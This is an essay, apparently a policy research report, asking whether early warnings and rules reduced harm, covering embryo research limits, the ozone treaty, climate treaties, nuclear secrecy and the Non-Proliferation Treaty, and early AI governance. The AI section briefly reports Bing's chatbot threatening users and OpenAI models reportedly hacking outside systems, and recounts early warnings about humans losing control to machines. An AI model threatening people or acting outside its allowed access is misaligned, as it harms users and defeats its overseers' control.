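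Before 2016, no laboratory was both able and eager to break the rule. The record would have been clean with or without it, so the 37 clean years are no evidence that the rule worked. The 1899 declaration against gas shells also had a perfect record until armies had gas shells. After 2016, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of eager laboratories. Suppose that, without a rule, each would have a 10% chance per year of doing what the rule forbids. With five such laboratories, the chance of ten clean years would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so a clean record is strong evidence of restraint. With only one, the chance would be 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the record is weak evidence.

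The 10% is invented, and real laboratories influence one another, so the figures are only an illustration. The rule is tested only when scientists want to go further, so ten years in which nobody did would be no better evidence than the 37 before them. Some scientists have asked for a longer limit, which shows that they want to go further and have waited.

The gene-editing record is harder to judge. Only one project is known in eight years, although thousands of fertility clinics handle embryos and the tools are cheap. The rule may explain only part of this, because most clinics have no wish to risk a patient's child on an unproven technique anyway. There may also be unknown cases, since a clinic that did it secretly would not appear in the table. A single breach also matters more here than under the fourteen-day limit. Growing an embryo to day 16 and then destroying it would offend many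 people and damage trust, but edited children live with the results, and their descendants may too.

### Breaking a rule and changing it

A rule can end because someone ignores it or because the people entitled to change it do so. In a 2024 speech, Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, argued for the second route, saying that being able to do something is not a sufficient reason to change the law but "does require us to ask the question" (HFEA).

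With mitochondrial donation, both happened to the same prohibition. The technique replaces the faulty energy-producing parts of a mother's egg with a donor's. These parts carry a little DNA of their own, which daughters pass on to their children. The HFEA spent years on scientific reviews and public consultation before Parliament made an exception to the ban on inherited change in 2015. In 2025, a clinic in Newcastle reported the births of eight children. The New York doctor whom Chan had in mind used a related method on a patient in Mexico, where no law prevented it, and announced the birth in 2016. Patients in Britain waited longer, but British regulators know who had the treatment and can follow the children.

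A serious objection to changing the limit, reported by Matthews and colleagues, is that scientists who drop it just as it becomes the only thing stopping them will look as if they never meant to keep it. People who disapproved of embryo research accepted it in 1990 partly because of the limit, and they would lose what they got in return if Parliament moved it to 28 days. Warnock's reasons for the limit don't support 28 days either, since the primitive streak appears and the nervous system starts to form well before then. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments* (2026) records the bishop telling the Lords that researchers should not go past day 14 because individuality still matters to an embryo's moral status.

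Chan answers that the committee only gave people assurance about embryos before day 14, and never claimed that something with full moral standing exists on day 15. She compares the limit to a fence that lets people look safely at the ground ahead before deciding whether to move the fence. She responds to the worry about a slippery slope by saying that some slopes ought to be slippery, and gives votes for women as an example.

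Her reply counters the idea that any change to the limit is a failure. It is a weaker answer to people who fear that the limit will move every time scientists reach it, and so never stop anything. The British record so far doesn't fit that pattern. Ten years have passed and the limit has not changed, though the regulator and many scientists want it to. A request for a further extension soon after researchers reached day 28 would be a bad sign.

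People who write early rules have to guess at the science, so they should plan for revision. They can reasonably ask that people obey a rule until someone with authority changes it, and that those who gain from the change don't make the decision alone. It would help to write down at the start which findings would justify a change. The 2015 summit did this for safety in general terms. Warnock's committee did not, which is partly why people are now arguing over what its reasons imply.

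### What would settle it

The best evidence about the fourteen-day limit would come from privately funded laboratories in countries with no legal limit. American universities have committees that review embryo research, and their files would show whether anyone has asked to go past day 14 and, if so, whether the committee refused or the scientists withdrew. If nobody has asked, the New York team's decision in 2016 is weaker evidence than it seems.

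If Parliament extended the British limit to 28 days, that would provide another test. American scientists, whose own law would not have changed, might still stop at 14 days, move to 28, or continue for as long as their embryos survive. Stopping at 28 would mean that they follow the international limit wherever it is set, even without a law requiring it. Going further would suggest that the 14-day limit had restrained them only while no respectable scientist had crossed it.

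The most informative event for inherited gene editing would be Congress keeping the ban even after base editing proves accurate. Companies would then have a working product and paying customers but no legal way to sell in the United States. Their licence applications and clinic contracts in other countries would show whether the norm affects them where American law does not apply.

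## Did early warning reduce the harm?

Researchers have kept to the fourteen-day limit on growing embryos for ten years, but nobody can say how much harm that prevented, because people disagree about whether growing an embryo to day 16 would harm anyone. The harms of skin cancer, a hotter climate and nuclear war are easier to judge, and scientists warned governments about each before most of the damage had happened. Finding out whether the warnings helped requires estimating how bad things would have become without them.

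### Estimating a world that never existed

Suppose a coastal town bans building on a low field before anyone has seen it flood. Thirty years later the sea floods the field and nobody dies. The town's residents want to know how many lives the ban saved.

An engineer could simulate the flood and estimate its depth fairly accurately, because water obeys known laws. But the number of deaths also depends on how many houses people would have built on the field without the ban, which the engineer has to guess. If everyone had always thought the field too damp to live on, the ban saved nobody.

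An economist could compare the town with others on the same coast, but the comparison would mislead if only towns with cautious builders passed bans. Comparing towns of similar wealth, size and height above the sea would reduce this selection effect, but the economist cannot match towns on a trait that nobody recorded, such as caution.

A historian who read the council's files might find, say, five refused applications to build on the field, which would show that somebody wanted to live there. But some builders may have known about the ban and never applied, and the files can't show what a later council would have done without it. Ord (2022), an Oxford philosopher who looked for lessons in the making of the atomic bomb, also points out that developing such a technology involves a lot of chance and might go differently a second time. He suggests reading the story as "a detailed account of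 another traveller's journey in a nearby land", and not as a map.

Because these methods go wrong in different places, an estimate is more believable when two of them agree.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, explained that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms that destroy ozone. Ozone blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom and can then react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

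Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss when DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were a danger to health. Many Americans gave up spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. Sweden, Norway and Canada did the same. World production fell for a few years, but other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s production was close to its 1974 level.

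In March 1985 twenty countries signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to study the problem but not to cut production. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this loss, because the models left out the ice clouds of the polar winter, which greatly speed up the destruction of ozone by chlorine. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause but did not foresee where the worst loss would occur or how quickly.

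In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They revised it in 1990 and 1992 to require rich countries to stop making CFCs by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010, and a fund paid for their switch to substitutes. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Every country has since joined, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

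### The world without the treaty

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated an atmosphere in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. In their model, ozone loss could cool the stratosphere and change the winds, which then changed the ozone further. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. The losses near the poles lasted all year. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing within five years because rising air had cooled the region enough to start the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, summer levels of skin-burning ultraviolet radiation had more than doubled at northern middle latitudes.

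*Estimation of Skin and Ocular Damage Avoided in the United States* estimates that the strengthened Montreal Protocol will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer, 2.3 million deaths from it and 63 million cataracts among people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100. About one in 190 of those cancers would have been fatal, and many of the patients are not yet born. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes the method in EPA's *Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework Model*. It combines satellite measurements, emissions forecasts and population data to estimate how many people ozone loss will make ill.

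*The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021), by Paul Young of Lancaster University and his colleagues, simulated the climate without the treaty. More ultraviolet light would have reached plants, damaging them so that they absorbed less carbon dioxide. By the end of the century, plants in the simulation absorbed only about 15% as much carbon as they do with the treaty, according to E&E News. That left an extra 115–235 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, enough to warm the world by 0.5–1.0°C. CFCs are also greenhouse gases and would have added about 1.7°C themselves. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* gives the total as about 2.5°C.

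The weak point in all these figures is the assumption about how people would have behaved. Production that grows by 3% a year reaches ten times its 1987 level by 2065, while production that grows by 1% a year only doubles. Governments would also have noticed people going blind and getting cancer, and would presumably have acted eventually. Young said in Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming* that he hoped the world would never have reached the catastrophe he had simulated. The figures are best read as an upper limit on what the treaty achieved.

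Measurements support a smaller claim with more confidence. Since about 2000, the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals above Antarctica has fallen a third of the way back to its level before the hole, according to WMO. The hole's size in any one year is weak evidence of recovery, because it also depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, and the 2026 hole, at 10.5 million square miles, was the largest in ten years. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (10–20%) larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. Most of the benefit is still to come, since scientists do not expect the hole to close until about the 2060s or 2070s.

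### How much the 1974 warning contributed

These simulations estimate the value of regulating at all. The value of warning early is smaller, because Farman's station had been measuring ozone since the 1950s and would have found the hole whether or not anyone had predicted it. People who favour waiting can fairly say that governments agreed to deep cuts only after scientists had measured serious damage.

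Farman's 1985 paper attributed the ozone hole to chlorine because Molina and Rowland had already worked out how chlorine destroys ozone. By then diplomats had the Vienna Convention to build on, and they agreed on the Montreal Protocol twenty-eight months after the paper appeared. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole played no part in the talks because nobody had yet proved its cause. If he was right, the earlier warning deserves most of the credit for the 1987 text, and the hole for the much stricter versions that followed.

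Saving even a modest amount of time would have been valuable. If CFC production had grown by 3% a year for ten years after 1987, factories would have made almost twelve times their 1987 output over that decade, and some CFCs stay in the air for about a century.

The Montreal Protocol also suited the countries that led it. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the American government estimated that compliance would cost the country $21 billion and yield about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from cancer. Cutting CFCs would have paid off for the United States even if no other country had joined. DuPont could hope to earn more from new chemicals than from CFCs, which were cheap and easy for anyone to make.

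That explanation leaves out where the substitutes came from. DuPont shelved its search for them in about 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could have them in about five years if regulation made the effort worthwhile. So the prospect of a rule helped create the interest in substitutes that later made the rule easy to keep. In March 1988, after a scientific panel confirmed the ozone losses, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, as it had promised thirteen years earlier.

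In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the reports and a Chinese crackdown. This is good evidence that the Montreal Protocol restrains people who would otherwise use CFCs.

### The same plan for the climate

In 1965 science advisers told President Lyndon Johnson that burning coal, oil and gas could increase carbon dioxide in the air by about 25% by 2000, enough to change the climate noticeably. The actual rise was about 15%. The advisers discussed scattering reflective particles on the sea to cool the planet, but did not suggest burning less fuel. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by about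 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Climate scientists still give 3°C as their best estimate.

The ozone forecasts were much less reliable than the climate forecasts. Between 1979 and 1984 the same academy cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. Governments still dealt with ozone before the climate, so the quality of the warning did not decide what they did.

Diplomats modelled the climate treaties on the ozone treaties. The climate convention of 1992, like the Vienna convention, stated a general aim and set up regular meetings, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added numerical limits, as the Montreal Protocol had done. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that people working on global warming should study the ozone agreement. But emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry rose from about 22 billion tonnes in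 1992 to about 38 billion in 2025.

Differences between the ozone and climate problems explain most of this. Refrigerators worked much as before when other fluids replaced CFCs. In the 1990s nothing could replace coal, oil and gas on the scale they were used, and they still supply about 80% of the world's energy. A few dozen companies made the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so a few companies could settle the matter, whereas nearly every power station, car and steelworks in the world emitted carbon dioxide.

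The cost was also far higher. Sunstein's comparison of the two protocols reported an estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Such estimates are very uncertain, and this one counts only benefits to Americans, but it shows why a self-interested government would treat the two problems differently. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that, like Kyoto, set limits for rich countries but not for poor ones, and the United States never joined.

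The diplomats also left out the parts of the ozone treaty that made it hard for countries to stay outside. Kyoto didn't ban trade with non-members or set a date for poorer countries' own limits to begin. A trade ban probably wouldn't have worked for fossil fuels, since every member would have had to give up a large part of its trade.

The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) estimated that the Kyoto Protocol cut the emissions of countries with limits by about 7%. Countries that expected low emissions were more willing to accept a limit, which made it hard to isolate the treaty's effect. To correct for this, they used membership of the International Criminal Court as a sign that a country tends to join international agreements, and assumed that membership does not itself affect emissions. They also found that the total emissions from making the goods people in these countries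 consumed did not fall, because people imported more, so some of the pollution had only moved abroad.

Policy has probably done more since then. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the UN expected existing policies to lead to more than 3°C of warming by 2100. By 2025 its estimate had fallen to about 2.8°C. Subsidies in Germany and China helped to make solar panels cheap, so fossil fuels now have the kind of substitute that CFCs had in the 1980s. That substitute came decades after the warnings, when people had already released about half of all the carbon dioxide they have emitted from fossil fuels.

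The ozone treaty also continued to help the climate. Many of the substitutes for CFCs turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, so the treaty's members agreed in 2016 to phase those down too. WMO expects this amendment, which 164 parties have ratified, to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

### Szilárd and the atomic bomb

In September 1933 Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, thought of a nuclear chain reaction while in London. If one neutron could make an atom release two, those two could make other atoms release four, and the energy would multiply. He patented the idea in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

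Historians disagree about what Szilárd wanted from his patent. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, writes that he meant to keep the idea from Hitler's scientists. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says Szilárd did not think a patent would stop the Germans and was trying to interest the British military. Katja Grace, who interviewed Wellerstein, was studying Szilárd for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report*, she concluded that Szilárd's motive is unclear and that the patent achieved neither aim.

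Wellerstein thinks the officials who ignored Szilárd were reasonable. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy atom, and Szilárd had no evidence for any process that would do what his patent required. He wanted to start experimenting with iridium, which is fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary". The years of thinking did help Szilárd when he heard in early 1939 that German chemists had split uranium, because he saw at once what it might mean.

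Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons escape when an atom splits. If two of them go on to split other atoms, eighty rounds of doubling split about 10²⁴ atoms, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium, in less than a millionth of a second. Szilárd found that uranium did release extra neutrons, and he asked physicists abroad not to publish on the subject. American, British and Danish physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. In April 1939 he published a figure of 3.5 neutrons for each split atom, which was one too high, and remarked that a chain reaction seemed possible. MIRI says his paper caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. His refusal defeated the campaign even though the field was small and most of its leaders had agreed.

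The campaign revived in 1940, when American physicists set up a committee to which journals sent papers on fission before printing them. Wellerstein describes a gradual shift from individual scientists withholding their own work, to this system, to civilian secrecy and finally, in 1943, military secrecy. The physicists expected the secrecy to be temporary, but much of it became permanent. Wellerstein regards the habits and institutions of secrecy as Szilárd's most important contribution.

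### Whether secrecy kept Germany from the bomb

The strongest argument that early warning helped is that secrecy about graphite may have hindered Germany's reactor work. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them, and in 1940 Enrico Fermi and Szilárd found that very pure graphite would work. They kept the result out of print. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. German physicists used heavy water instead, which was scarce and came mostly from one plant in Norway that the Allies sabotaged and bombed. If they had read Fermi's result, they might have looked for purer graphite.

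Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways the war could have gone. But she added that this may have made little difference, because Germany was far behind for unrelated reasons. In 1942 the German army gave up hope of a bomb in time to affect the war. With hindsight, the German programme was not going to succeed, but the physicists did not know that, so secrecy was still a sensible precaution, like the biologists' pause in 1974.

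Secrecy can also alert rivals, who may notice when a whole field suddenly stops publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this meant the Americans were working on a bomb. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so his letter may not have changed much.

A more serious objection is that warning people about the bomb helped create it. In August 1939 Szilárd drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, telling President Roosevelt that such a weapon might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account, in which the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

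Wellerstein disputes this, and doubts that the date of the bomb would have changed if nobody had sent the letter. The letter led to a small committee that paid for experiments, but by 1941 American scientists thought a bomb would probably be too difficult to be worth the effort. They changed their minds because a British committee reported that the United States could build one fairly easily. The American committee's chairman did not pass the report on, so a British emissary came over to find out why and persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran much of the country's military research. In late 1942 Bush asked for $400 million to produce bombs, and the project eventually cost $2 billion.

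Even if Szilárd's letter was not to blame, the objection stands, because the British report also began with a warning. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that about a kilogram of one kind of uranium might be enough for a bomb, which was a large underestimate. They told the British government that Germany might be building one and that the best defence was to have the same weapon. Germany never came close to building a bomb, but the fear that it would led the Allies to build one. Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready, and the United States used it on Japan, killing more than 100,000 people.

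Without the warnings, someone would probably still have started a bomb programme within a few years, because Joliot-Curie's paper was public and physicists in several countries understood it. The warnings most likely changed who got the bomb first and when, but hardly affected whether anyone would get it. Szilárd and Bush also foresaw an arms race and wanted international control before other countries had the weapon. The resulting proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed.

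### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let inspectors check their nuclear materials. Only North Korea left in the treaty's first fifty years, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and no country has built the weapons while inspectors had full access to its programme.

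Kennedy's forecast can't serve as the counterfactual, though, because he may have been wrong. The selection effect is a problem here too. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three hypothetical kinds of member. One has no interest in nuclear weapons and gives up nothing by signing. Another wants them but signs under pressure from allies, and inspectors and the threat of sanctions then stand in its way. A third signs under one leader and regrets it under the next. All three have good reason to claim they never wanted the bomb, so asking members won't reveal which kind they are.

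South Korea seems to have been the second kind. It was pursuing a weapon in the early 1970s and joined the treaty in 1975 under strong American pressure. But the United States also protected South Korea, and might have stopped the programme without a treaty. Iraq, also a member, hid a weapons programme until its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, and the discovery led to stricter inspections.

Statisticians had not agreed either. Of thirteen earlier studies, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no clear link. Governments hide their programmes, so scholars disagree about when each one began and ended. There are also so few cases that reclassifying one or two can reverse a result.

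In their 2016 article *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve the selection problem. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely it was to have joined the treaty, given what scholars can measure about it. They then paired country-years inside the treaty with very similar ones outside it, and compared how often countries in each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated chance of pursuing them in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

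The method can match countries only on traits that have been measured, and governments that want the bomb hide it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much that could matter. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and that a country that secretly wants the bomb pursues it in 30% of years, while any other country does so in 1%. To produce the study's figures, about 20% of the matched non-members would need to secretly want the bomb, against only 0.5% of the members. That is a large gap between countries with similar measured traits, but it is possible, since a leader who secretly wants a bomb has a reason not to sign. Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests also showed that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result.

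Another statistical study, which the Rising Powers Initiative summarises, found that the non-proliferation system discourages countries from starting a weapons programme, but that countries which already have one become less likely to abandon it. The treaty probably did reduce the spread of nuclear weapons, though by less than the sixfold difference suggests, because some of the hidden differences between countries must remain. It's harder to say how many wars or explosions this prevented.

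### Ranking the evidence

The four cases rank as follows by how strongly the evidence shows that harm fell.

| Rank | Case | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ozone | Chemicals in the air have declined, and simulations show what more of them would have done | How much production would have grown, and when governments would have acted anyway |
| 2 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Similar countries pursued the bomb much less often as members | Members may have wanted it less to begin with |
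| 3 | Climate | Kyoto cut members' own emissions by about 7%, and forecasts of warming have since come down | Members imported more, and world emissions rose by about 70% after 1992 |
| 4 | Nuclear secrecy, 1939–1943 | Germany may have lacked a useful result on graphite | Germany was far from a bomb for other reasons |

The order of the last two cases, climate and the physicists' secrecy, is debatable. The climate warnings failed on a far larger scale, and climate might come last if the cases were ranked by the share of expected harm prevented. It ranks above secrecy here because economists can measure some reduction in emissions, while nobody can identify a harm that the physicists' silence averted. The table omits recombinant DNA because the organisms that biologists feared appear never to have been dangerous, so there was probably no harm for precautions to reduce.

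## What early governance of AI has produced

Frisch and Peierls warned the British government about the atomic bomb five years before the first one exploded, whereas the first warnings about intelligent machines came more than sixty years before any company promised to act on them. In a 1951 lecture the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that once machines could think, they would soon surpass people, and that people should expect to lose control to them at some stage. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who studied automatic control, argued in *Science* in 1960 that a machine might act too quickly for anyone to intervene, so people had better be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they wanted. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on wartime codes with Turing, reasoned that a machine more intelligent than any person could design an even more intelligent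 one, and called the result an "intelligence explosion".

For decades, no rule followed. A legislator who took Good seriously in 1965 would not have known what to forbid, because no computer of the time could do anything like what he described. The first warning that a large part of the field signed was the open letter of January 2015 on keeping AI safe. By then Google had owned DeepMind for about a year, and DeepMind aimed to build human-level AI.

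### The race principle and the weapons pledge

Most of the 23 principles that researchers and executives agreed at Asilomar in 2017 are too general for anyone to say whether a company has broken them. The fifth, which the Future of Life Institute titled "Race Avoidance", is more specific: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." But it leaves out what counts as cutting a corner, who would check, and what a team should do if its rivals refuse. The institute acknowledged the difficulty that August, when *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) explained that the first team to make a breakthrough would win the money, the prestige and the market, so every team had reason to hurry. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, and a 2023 resolution on LegiScan, a database of state legislation, reprints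 all 23, but such resolutions place no duties on anyone.

The race principle began to conflict with companies' commercial interests in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the public's enthusiasm showed how much money was at stake. Ten weeks later Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, put a more advanced model into its Bing search engine, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Bing's chatbot threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days.

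Rivals did cooperate a little. Four founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. But according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The reported conduct is a clear case of the corner-cutting the principle refers to.

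Google's promise about weapons was easier to check, and it soon affected the company's business decisions. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published a list of uses of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the necessary certifications.

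Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and a colleague said that companies and governments in democracies should work together on AI that supports national security. By then OpenAI had dropped its own ban on military uses, and Meta had opened its models to the US military. Google had kept its promise for nearly seven years, and gave it up when the work had become more valuable and rivals were taking it. People who think companies follow their interests would expect that, but they would have more trouble explaining a dispute in February 2026. The US Department of War demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, and the government told its agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote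 that this stance could have seriously damaged the company, in a reply to critics that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### A pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed it. The request would have bound companies immediately because it covered work they were already doing or planning. No company is known to have stopped because of it. Google was training its Gemini models, which it announced in May. Elon Musk signed the letter, set up his own AI company at about the same time, and released its first model in November.

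OpenAI might still have seemed to be following the letter's call for a pause. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Anyone who had checked only on GPT-5 would have mistaken a gap in OpenAI's schedule for an effect of the letter.

The biologists who paused in 1974 had asked for much less, and several of them were giving up their own experiments. Few of the 2023 signatories ran a laboratory that could train anything like GPT-4. But on 12 September 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, made a similar request in an essay, urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports his essay alongside METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about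 twice as fast as a year earlier.

METR worked from internal data that Anthropic supplied between mid-August and late October, so its estimate mostly describes the months before the essay and can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. Anthropic has agreed to have outside evaluators work inside the company as part of what it calls pacing the frontier. In November it also released Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* introduced as the most powerful model in the world.

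### Promises made to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary promises to the White House. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company test models for dangers before release, share what they learned about risks, guard the models' trained parameters against theft, and let outsiders report flaws. They also agreed to help people recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease. Nine more companies joined over the next year, and Apple joined last.

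*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the sixteen companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight promises, using what each company had disclosed in public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was about 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on guarding their models against theft, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

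A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since a company that guarded its models well but didn't disclose how would also get zero. Nor does OpenAI's score of 83% show that the promises changed anything, because it had already hired outsiders to test GPT-4 before it made them. Researchers could separate the effect of the promises from what companies were already doing by also scoring each company's practices in the year before it signed. The study attributes the shortcomings to the design of the promises, which were often vague and came with no way to monitor them.

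Sixteen companies, including some from China and the Middle East, made more exact promises, with a deadline, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework states which model abilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

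Painter (2025) said in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk to security specialists, that there were as many as twenty signatories just before the Paris summit. A year later Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted twelve companies with such frameworks, so if twenty signed, at least eight had not kept even the easiest part of the promise. Having a framework did not guarantee openness. Google released its most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025 and published a short safety report only about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul promises.

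On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a third set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls and no new legal duties. As Basu reports, the one-page text calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. This partly fixes the main fault of the 2023 promises, but the companies choose the evaluators, and three of the signatories had already disclosed safety incidents that year.

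### The company frameworks meet their limits

METR worked out the idea behind safety frameworks in early 2023. It wanted each developer to name the model abilities it would be unprepared to handle. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, for example, the company would first need reliable refusals and enough security to stop anyone stealing the model. A company that was not ready would halt. Painter, METR's policy director, likes this arrangement because people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can accept it. If the dangerous abilities never arrive, the rule never requires a company to halt.

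Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The sentence that attracted most attention, quoted in PC Gamer, was that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents within months. Painter says such policies led companies to hire more security and safety staff than they otherwise would have, because leaders could see that missing safeguards might one day delay a product. He advises the companies, so he has seen this firsthand, but he also has an interest in the policies' success.

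The policy first constrained Anthropic in May 2025, when the company could no longer rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone with basic training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic followed the policy and switched on the next set of safeguards, including classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. According to Amodei, these safeguards are strict enough that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own leniency. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had made the accompanying security standard a little easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders.

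OpenAI revised its framework the same spring, adding a clause that lets it loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Outside reviewers rated the companies' frameworks poorly. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored them on 65 criteria that summer. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) quotes SaferAI's chief executive calling it a big step that companies had written their plans down at all. Anthropic received the best score, 35 out of 100, and also the best grade from the Future of Life Institute, a C+ (Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025)).

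In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise to pause, before any model had triggered it. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they did not persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, stopping spies from the most capable states would probably require a government's help. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing safeguards, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a risk report every three to six months and a public list of nonbinding safety goals on which Anthropic grades itself.

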